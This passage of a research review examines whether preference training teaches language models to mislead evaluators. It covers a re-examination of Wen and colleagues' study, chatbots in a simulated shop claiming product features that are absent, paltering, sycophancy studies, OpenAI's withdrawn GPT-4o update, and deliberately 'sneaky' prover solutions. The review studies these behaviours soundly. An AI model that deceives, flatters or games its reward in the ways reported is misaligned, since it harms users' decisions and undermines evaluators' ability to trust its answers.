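In the true-reward control, correctness rose in both tasks. Wen and colleagues describe the reward as the only change, so the reading model presumably saw the same shortened stories and still improved, either by learning from the questions it could answer or from clues in the wording of the options. This counts against the strongest version of the criticism, that the model had no way to improve and could only learn to persuade.

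The control doesn't settle the dispute, however, because both sides blame a flawed reward. Wen and colleagues say it had the weaknesses of human judgment, while Chandna and colleagues say it lacked the story. An answer key has neither problem, so training on it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Two claims with different support

Wen and colleagues' study supports two claims, and the re-examination affects them very differently. The first is that people accepted wrong answers more often, by 18 to 24 percentage points, when the answers came from the study's trained models. The faults in the code give little reason to doubt this, because they concern how the models learned to write answers. The people who judged answers to the reading questions had the full passage, and a convincing argument for a wrong answer misled them whether it came from sound training or from a bug.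 The finding still rests on a single trained model for each reward.

The support for the broader claim, that ordinary preference training produces such answers, is now much weaker. Both reading settings used a reward model that didn't have the story, so neither closely resembles training in which raters can check at least some of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues repaired one of these settings, and training then made the model far more accurate. They didn't repeat the training with the task-specific reward, but it had the same faults, and they see no reason why those faults wouldn't affect that setting too. The remaining support is the programming result, which relied on ten evaluators and deliberately easy tests.

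The repaired run doesn't establish the opposite claim either. Its final model still answered 28% of questions wrongly, and nobody has measured how convincing those answers are. If people's false-positive rate rose as it did in the original study, from 46.7% to 70.2%, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted would fall from about 24% (0.51 × 0.467) to about 20% (0.28 × 0.702). Users would accept fewer wrong answers, but each one would be harder to catch. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people. But the fact that reward and accuracy rose together doesn't rule out such exploitation, since the reward could also have risen on the answers that stayed wrong.

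Experiments with language models as judges suggest that the gap can grow even when no document is missing. It usually grew in Zhou's and Wang's experiments, where the judges saw complete mathematics problems. A well-informed grader may also only delay the problem. Accuracy eventually fell in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, so it might also have peaked and then fallen in a longer version of the repaired run. Model judges may be easier or harder to fool than people, though.

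Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. But they argue that the study reveals little about how often it happens in ordinary training with paid raters, and that its effect sizes are probably inflated.

Testing whether the result holds would require people to judge answers from before and after a repaired training run. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a replication for either the reading task or the programming task.

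## Do higher user ratings go with better outcomes for users?

Most of the experiments so far used questions with a right answer. People also ask chatbots what to buy or how to reply to a message, and these questions rarely have an answer key. Researchers can instead use what happens to the user to measure how good a reply was, and the user's satisfaction to measure how good it looked. The two can differ because people usually rate a reply before they know how the advice turned out.

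### Rating before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated shop to compare satisfaction with outcomes. A customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the products' features, so the customer has to ask about them. The customer then buys something or leaves, and rates the service from 1 to 5 (the *immediate rating*). After learning whether the purchase meets the requirement, the customer gives a second rating (the *hindsight rating*).

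The outcome also gets a true utility score, which doesn't depend on the customer's opinion. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if two of the televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

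A customer who rates a chatbot right after talking to it is partly predicting how well the purchase will work, based on what the chatbot just said. Training on these immediate ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for raising expectations, even if the product can't meet them. Exaggeration helps the chatbot much less if customers see the outcome before they give a rating.

Some outcomes take a long time to appear, so Liang and colleagues also derived how much a rater can miss by looking too early. Suppose each step into the future counts γ times as much as the step before, where γ is less than 1, and the reward at any step can vary by at most R. If a rater has seen N steps of outcomes, the measured difference in utility between two chatbots is within

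γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

of the true difference. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 at N = 0, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. It applies to outcomes that really happen, and simulated outcomes add errors of their own.

Liang and colleagues used simulated outcomes for training because letting real people make bad purchases would be costly and ethically difficult. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. It talked to two shops' chatbots and picked the one with the better service, either straight after the conversations or after seeing the outcomes. For each kind of advice, the team collected 10,000 of these comparisons and used them to train chatbots based on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

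During training on immediate feedback, the simulated customer's satisfaction rose while true utility fell. In one setting, Llama-2-7B finished with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average true utility of −0.71. The same model trained on hindsight feedback finished with a true utility of 0.18.

### What happened with human customers

The team then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited through the research platform Prolific. In each of 10 shopping scenarios, 10 people used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 10 used the one trained on hindsight. Participants chose what to ask, and the chatbot answered with replies generated in advance. After learning the outcome, buyers also said whether they would keep or return the product, and the team used these answers to calculate a regret rate.

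| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, which is well within what chance would produce, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.14. But customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did worse on average than if they had all left without buying anything.

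We can also use the published average and standard deviation of true utility to estimate how many people bought a product that failed their requirement. Such a purchase scores −1, and the only other possible scores are 0 and positive numbers up to 1, so the average and standard deviation limit how often −1 occurred. By this estimate, about half of the people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback bought a product that failed their requirement, compared with 6% to 15% of those who used the other chatbot.

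Liang and colleagues found that people who gave higher immediate ratings to the chatbot trained on hindsight also tended to have better outcomes (p = 0.0005), but they found no significant correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47). A developer who confirmed that satisfaction ratings tracked outcomes for the first chatbot and then used them to evaluate the second would have been misled.

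The human study has no untrained chatbot, so it can't show that training raised people's ratings or made their outcomes worse. It shows only that two chatbots with nearly equal ratings led to very different outcomes. It also covers just 10 scenarios with prepared replies, and the analysis treats the participants as independent, so the p-values probably overstate how confident we can be about other conversations. The participants also shopped to meet a requirement the experimenters gave them, so a bad purchase didn't hurt them.

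Liang and colleagues separately checked whether the simulated customer made the same choices as real people. In 10 scenarios from the training set, 30 people per scenario chose between two shops, and Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the majority every time. This result is encouraging, but it is also compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%.

### False claims before and after training

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, July 2025) reuses the shop and the models trained on immediate feedback. It adds the missing comparison with untrained models, though apparently without human customers. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

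The team judged whether the chatbot's claims were true by comparing them with the product information given to the chatbot. In each of 1,200 scenarios, they took the cheapest product and created three versions of its information, in which it had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or left the feature unspecified. A language model then read the chatbot's reply and recorded whether it claimed that the product had the feature. The table gives the share of Llama-3-8B's replies that made this claim.

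| Feature of the cheapest product | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three versions were equally common, we can calculate how often the product information supported the model when it told a customer that the cheapest product had the feature. It did so 73% of the time before training but only 39% afterwards, compared with 33% for picking a scenario at random. Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way, claiming absent features in 71% of cases after training, up from 19%.

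The chatbot seems to have kept the information it was misreporting. When Liang and colleagues used a multiple-choice question to ask it directly whether the product had the feature, its answers changed much less after training than its claims to customers did. They summarize this with a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the probability the model assigns to a statement and whether it asserts that statement. The index rose by 0.285 after training. They acknowledge, however, that token probabilities are a rough measure of what a model represents internally.

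Satisfaction rose at the same time. After training, more than 80% of replies got the top rating of 5, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. The share before training was roughly a third if that means percentage points, or a little over half if it is a relative increase.

The paper doesn't say explicitly who gave these ratings. It refers to "evaluators" and in one place to humans making poor decisions, but it describes no human customers. The models and outcome measures come from the earlier study, in which Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, so the ratings very probably came from a model too. If so, the rise in top ratings shows that the chatbot learned to satisfy the kind of simulated customer it had been trained on, as in the experiments with model judges, but not that people would have been more satisfied. The rise in false claims doesn't depend on who gave the ratings, because the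 team checked the claims against the product information.

People did help check another measure, in which OpenAI's o3-mini labeled four kinds of misleading language. These included unverified claims and *paltering*, which means saying something true in order to mislead. One trained chatbot, asked for a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, recommended a cheaper model that "may meet your requirement" and praised its other features, but didn't mention that its filter type was unspecified. The paper reports that after training, paltering increased by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6% in the shop. On two sets of prompts outside the shop, all four kinds increased by only about 4% to 10%.

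In the larger of two checks, 1,200 people judged replies for these kinds of language, with 10 people on each judgment. They barely agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The model's labels matched the majority's 90% of the time for unverified claims but 70% for paltering. The comparison with the product information is therefore stronger evidence than the labels.

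Neither of the two studies by Liang and colleagues had people rate the same chatbot before and after preference training and then learn the outcome. That experiment would show directly whether training makes people's satisfaction a worse guide to outcomes.

### Agreeing with the user

A chatbot can also please users by telling them what they believe or want to hear at the expense of the truth, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer.

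To see whether raters encourage this, the team first analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's human feedback data. GPT-4 labeled the replies for 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, but raters also favored truthful replies. The effect of any single feature on a reply's chance of being preferred was at most about 6 percentage points.

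The team then tested how the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored true and false answers. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They compared a sycophantic reply that convincingly agreed with the user, a reply that only corrected the user, and a reply that also explained the correction. The reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher than the correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

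Five crowd-workers without internet access also compared each sycophantic reply with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so their preferences reflect how persuasive the replies were, not the pleasure of being agreed with. Actual users might favor agreement more. However, the sycophantic replies were unusually strong, because the researchers had used another reward model to select each one from 4,096 attempts.

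Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the selected replies repeated users' mistakes less often and were less influenced by users' suggested answers. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give biased feedback on work that users said they liked or disliked. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when that training began.

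In another test, the team told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception and used the reward model to select one. This made the replies more truthful overall, but for the hardest misconceptions the selected reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. Always selecting a truthful reply when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the selected reply was sycophantic even though a truthful one was available.

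Later work has made it less clear which stage of training is responsible. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from different stages of training. The tendency to abandon a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but appeared in every version with further training. For some of those versions, the further training was only imitation training, so preference training can't be the sole cause. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

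*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy and concludes that current work doesn't evaluate how people perceive it. A measured rise in sycophancy therefore doesn't establish that users like the replies better, or that they fail to notice the sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

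OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

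Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model while others kept the old one. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people use the product. But some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

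The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is similar to the reasoning behind hindsight ratings, although users may stay satisfied if they never discover a mistake.

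The episode is good evidence that user ratings and expert judgment can disagree in a real product. The size of the disagreement is unknown, because OpenAI published no rates for thumbs-up ratings, sycophantic replies or bad outcomes, and the testers' unease isn't a measure of correctness. The automated evaluations missed the problem rather than contradicting the experts, because none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also changed several things at once and didn't publish results with each change removed, so the account of the thumbs-up signal's role is still only the company's early assessment.

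### Ratings in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a later study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, does compare user ratings with a measure of possible harm. The researchers used automated tools to search 1.5 million of users' conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. They call this *disempowerment potential*. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

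Severe cases were rare. The most common type, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though rates were higher on personal topics such as relationships. Among conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The news site The Decoder reported that this pattern reversed in some of the conversations.

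Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to disempower the user. Using it to train a model might therefore leave the problem in place, though they didn't train one in this test.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential appeared to grow over the period, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the researchers don't attribute the rise to any model. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

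This evidence comes from real users, on a larger scale than any laboratory study, but it compares conversations rather than versions of a model before and after training. People who click a rating button may differ from those who don't, and someone in distress may give a thumbs-up because the conversation was comforting, whatever its effect on their judgment. The researchers also usually couldn't see what users did next, so the measure concerns what a conversation could lead to. They did find people who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These comments resemble hindsight ratings, but the researchers could analyze only single conversations, so they would have missed any regret that users didn't mention in the same chat.

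## Do imitation and training on correctness alone also open a gap?

Wen and colleagues and Zhou each ran true-reward controls, which suggest that the gap widens because training rewards approval. But a model could also learn to sound convincing by copying another model's answers, and a model trained only on correctness could write solutions that people can't check.

### Copying another model's answers

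In early 2023 several groups trained open models to imitate ChatGPT and reported that the results were nearly as good. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's replies, most of which users had posted online.

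About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. They rated about 70% of the imitators' replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, so they didn't see a large difference in quality.

Tests with known answers did show a gap. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics in Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31% and the LLaMA models scored as follows.

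| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 17% | 20% |
| Imitation of ChatGPT's replies to all kinds of prompts | 10% | 15% |
| Imitation of ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

Some of these differences may come from format. The test requires an exact match with the reference answer, so a model that has learned to chat could lose points without losing knowledge, while the narrow training set consisted of answers a few words long. But broad imitation also did not improve performance on multiple-choice exam questions or programming tasks, so there is little sign that it taught the models anything new.

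The imitators did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base LLaMA model also wrote a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the imitator with the most training and 83% for ChatGPT when it answered a second time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the base model's replies and in 99% after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data.

Style is easier to copy than knowledge because almost every training example displays it, whereas a particular fact may appear in only one. Gudibande and colleagues also point out that when ChatGPT's reply contains something the imitator hasn't learned, copying that reply trains the imitator to guess. When asked how one reinforcement-learning method, actor-critic, improves on an older one called REINFORCE, their best imitator produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but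 it described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic.

The study doesn't measure the gap directly. The workers compared replies with ChatGPT's instead of accepting or rejecting them, and they judged different prompts from the ones in the tests. The study also has no such ratings for the base models, though Gudibande and colleagues say that these often failed to follow instructions at all. The results show that a model can get high ratings despite weak knowledge, but they don't include a false-positive rate before or after imitation.

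### When the copied text includes reasoning

Developers now often train smaller models on the output of *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In this case, copying the style can itself be useful. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) finds that a model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 came to use logical connectors and human-sounding phrases about as often as R1 does, and suggests that this way of reasoning is more effective.

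Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They took eight puzzle-like tasks on which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached about 30% accuracy through reinforcement learning alone. When the model imitated explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini before the same reinforcement learning, it reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples (up to 512). They trained the model on the explanations without the final answers, so it wasn't simply memorizing solutions.

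*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small models that copy how a larger model reflects on its work without the underlying logic. They sometimes repeat themselves until they run out of room to answer.

People don't necessarily prefer the reasoning that is best to train models on, either. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four models on different kinds of reasoning about the timing of events. R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy in three of the four, but 25 people rated it only about 3.4 out of 5 on average for qualities such as clarity and consistency with the facts. Another 25 people gave ratings between 4.5 and 4.9 to short traces that an algorithm built from the relevant facts, although these traces were among the worst to train on.

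So the 2023 conclusion that imitation transfers style without substance doesn't hold for reasoning in general. But these two experiments don't show whether the gap has closed, because neither measured how often people accept an imitator's wrong answers. Bhambri and colleagues asked people how interpretable the reasoning was, and Yu and colleagues used no human evaluators.

### Rewarding only the right answer

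Rewarding a model only for correct final answers does not train it to write solutions that people can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured how this affects people's ability to check solutions. They took a model from the GPT-4 family that had some training on written-out mathematics and trained it with reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Accuracy rose strongly, but the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

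The team then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from the starting model and from two later points in training. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper, and each saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model. They judged the trained model's solutions more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably. Kirchner and colleagues give the results only as charts, but OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports "nearly twice as many errors".

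This is good evidence that training on correctness can make answers harder to check, but it doesn't show which way the gap moved, because the paper doesn't separate wrong solutions that people accepted from right ones they rejected. Suppose a trained model is right 90% of the time, and people misjudge 30% of a sample of its solutions that is half right and half wrong (invented figures). If they accept 30% of the wrong solutions and reject 30% of the right ones, approval is 66% and the gap is −24 points. If they accept 60% of the wrong ones and reject none of the right ones, approval is 96% and the gap is +6 points. People probably tend to reject text they can't follow, which would make a good model look worse than it is, but this is a guess.

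Longer solutions take longer to read, so under the time limit some of the extra errors may come from length alone. People with ten minutes might make fewer of them.

### Training for solutions that can be checked

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep the solutions readable by adding a *verifier*, a model with about a thousandth of the solver's training compute. They used the answer key to train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the solver to convince the verifier in two roles, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role.

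Let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The solver's reward is

- s, if s is positive and the answer suits the role
- −s, if s is positive and the answer doesn't suit the role
- −1, if s is zero or negative

After each round, a new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, so tricks that worked before tend to stop working. One early wrong solution rambles about what lemonade is. In a later one, the solver calculates how much paint two flatmates need for 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons rather than three. Everything else in the solution follows correctly.

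By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model. The model also kept about half of the accuracy gain that training on correctness alone had produced. Kirchner and colleagues call the missing half a *legibility tax*. Training used no human judgments, so making solutions checkable for a small model had also made them checkable for people. However, with a verifier as large as the solver, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read, and with one ten times smaller than usual, training became unstable.

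The tax may be avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solver unchanged and trains a separate model to translate its solutions into a checkable form, which improved legibility without lowering accuracy. The evidence for this improvement is qualitative so far, and the paper leaves tests with people for future work. It also suggests that part of the original tax arose because the solver could not reason before writing the solution the verifier would see.

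### Can people check what reasoning models write?

Many current models do have that room, since they reason first and then write a separate answer. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1 and two other models often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1, almost never wrote such text. This suggests that reinforcement learning caused it.

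The size of this effect is in doubt. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of the R1 experiment with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had originally scored above 7. Some of the strange text may therefore come from how a provider runs the model. Illegible reasoning also won't directly affect approval if an evaluator sees only the final answer.

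Yu and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning contains enough information for a reader to work out the answer. They removed the answer from the reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to infer it from the rest, once with the question and once without. If both attempts gave the same answer, they counted the reasoning as sufficient. Training on correctness alone lowered sufficiency on 17 of 40 tasks and raised it reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. Adding sufficiency to the reward raised it again without clearly reducing accuracy, so the legibility tax doesn't appear in every setting.

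Even readable reasoning can be wrong when the answer is right. Puduppully (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested models on synthetic mathematics problems for which a program can check every step. The models had trained only on valid reasoning, yet on the hardest problems 31.6% of their correct answers came with invalid reasoning. In over half of those cases, the model used the wrong quantities but made no arithmetic or syntax errors, so a person who checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

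These recent experiments mostly use programs or other models as readers. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Kirchner and colleagues' timed test with human readers on a current reasoning model's answers.

### One starting model, three kinds of training

The studies above differ in their models, tasks and evaluators, so we can't tell from comparing their results which kind of training opens a gap. A cleaner experiment would train three copies of one starting model on the same questions: one to imitate another model's answers, one to maximize approval, and one to maximize correctness according to an answer key. The starting model and all three copies would then answer the same new questions, and people would accept or reject each answer without knowing which model wrote it.

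Four explanations for the gap predict different results:

| Explanation | After imitation | After training on approval | After training on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion:** a reward for favorable verdicts teaches a model how to win them | Approval changes only as much as correctness warrants; false-positive rate flat | Approval and false-positive rate rise; correctness flat | Approval and correctness rise; false-positive rate flat |
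| **Polish:** people trust a fluent, confident style wherever it comes from | Approval and false-positive rate rise; correctness flat | Approval and false-positive rate rise; correctness flat | Approval and correctness rise; false-positive rate flat unless the style changes |
| **Subtlety:** better models make mistakes that are harder to spot | False-positive rate rises only if correctness does | False-positive rate rises only if correctness does | Approval, correctness and false-positive rate all rise |
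| **Illegibility:** nothing rewards a model for being easy to follow | Little change if the copied answers are clear | Little change | Correctness rises, but approval lags or falls as people reject more right answers |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Subtler mistakes can't fully explain the gap, because in Zhou's main experiment the judge accepted more wrong answers while accuracy stayed flat. The imitation arm is the best test of whether persuasion or polish is responsible, since imitation can change a model's style without rewarding approval. For the model trained on correctness, the most important measure is how often people reject right answers (the false-negative rate), because illegible solutions would raise it and subtler mistakes wouldn't.

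The design has two possible confounds. ChatGPT had been through RLHF before Gudibande and colleagues trained models to imitate it, so human approval had already shaped the style those models learned. A fair imitation arm needs a teacher without such training, or answers written by people. Imitation also uses a different algorithm from reinforcement learning. Experimenters could remove that difference by training all three copies through imitation. One copy would learn from another source's answers, one from the starting model's own answers that evaluators accepted, and one from its own answers that match the answer key.

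Correctness training creates a further problem, because the questions a better model still gets wrong are probably harder, and people may find answers to harder questions more difficult to judge, whichever model wrote them. The false-positive rates should therefore be measured on questions that all four models got wrong, much as Wen and colleagues did with two models.

Existing studies cover parts of this comparison:

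| Study | Imitation | Approval | Correctness | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues | Yes, but people rated prompts without an answer key | No | No | People |
| Wen and colleagues | Only as the starting point | Yes, through stand-ins for human verdicts | Yes | People |
| Zhou | No | Yes | Yes | Model judges |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Only as the starting point | Only in a flawed pilot | Yes | People |

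Kirchner and colleagues came closest to an approval arm with human evaluators in their pilot. They rewarded the solver only for the verifier's score and retrained the verifier between rounds. They found no significant change from round to round in how accurately people judged the solutions. But only 10 people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have hidden a change.

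Wen and colleagues have the most complete design, but the faults in their code affect the reading task, and their starting models had already been trained by imitation. People accepted over 40% of those models' wrong answers in the reading task before reinforcement learning began, and nobody measured how much of that came from imitation. None of the four studies had people judge both a model trained by imitation and its base model on the same questions with known answers.

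## How much do mistakes in the answer key distort the measurement?

If the answer key is wrong about an answer and the evaluator is right, a study counts the evaluator's verdict as a mistake. Enough of these cases can make evaluators look easier to fool after training, even though they haven't changed.

### How a faulty key makes raters look fooled

Suppose raters always accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the answer key gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of items. A model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right before training and 800 right afterwards.

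Before training, the key mistakenly fails 50 of the 500 right answers and correctly fails 450 of the 500 wrong ones. The raters accept 45 of those 50 right answers (90%) and 45 of those 450 wrong answers (10%). So they accept 90 of the 500 answers that the key fails, and the measured false-positive rate is 18%.

After training, the key marks as incorrect 80 of the 800 right answers and 180 of the 200 wrong ones. The raters accept 72 of those 80 right answers and 18 of those 180 wrong ones. That is 90 accepted answers again, but now out of only 260 that the key marked incorrect, so the measured false-positive rate is about 35%, even though the true rate was 10% both before and after training.

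Let c be the share of answers that are truly right and k the key's error rate. Of the answers that the key fails, the share that are actually right is

w = ck / (ck + (1 − c)(1 − k))

and the measured false-positive rate is a weighted average:

measured rate = w × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − w) × (true false-positive rate)

In the example, w rises from 10% to 31% because a better model makes fewer real mistakes and gives more right answers, some of which the key marks wrong. When the model is as accurate as the key, w reaches one half. With this key and a model that is right 90% of the time, the same raters would appear to accept 50% of wrong answers.

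A false-positive rate is supposed to describe the raters, regardless of what proportion of the answers are right. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows with simulations that such measures vary with that proportion when the reference standard is imperfect.

The calculation assumes that the key's mistakes are equally common on questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. It also assumes that raters are as likely to accept a right answer when the key is mistaken about it as when it isn't, and likewise for a wrong answer.

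The assumption about raters is doubtful, since a question that misled the key's author may mislead raters too. Suppose raters share the key's mistakes on the 10% of items where it is faulty, so that they accept 90% of the answers it passes and 10% of those it fails. The measured false-positive rate is then 10% before and after training, while the true rate is 18%. Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96% when its errors are moderately correlated with those of the reference test.

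### How often are keys and tests wrong?

A 10% error rate is not extreme for difficult benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 coding tasks from open-source Python projects. A model is given a problem description and the code before the fix, and its solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts reviewed each one to remove flawed tasks.

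OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many flawed tasks remained in the benchmark. For an audit published in February, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. One task was to add a feature to a code-analysis tool, and the tests failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out.

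The audit covered only 27.6% of the benchmark, and OpenAI chose those tasks because a model often failed them. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 82 of the 500 tasks would be flawed. That is about 16%, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks, had estimated.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set built in a similar way, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, five per task, also reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. However, the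 LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of the entire set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

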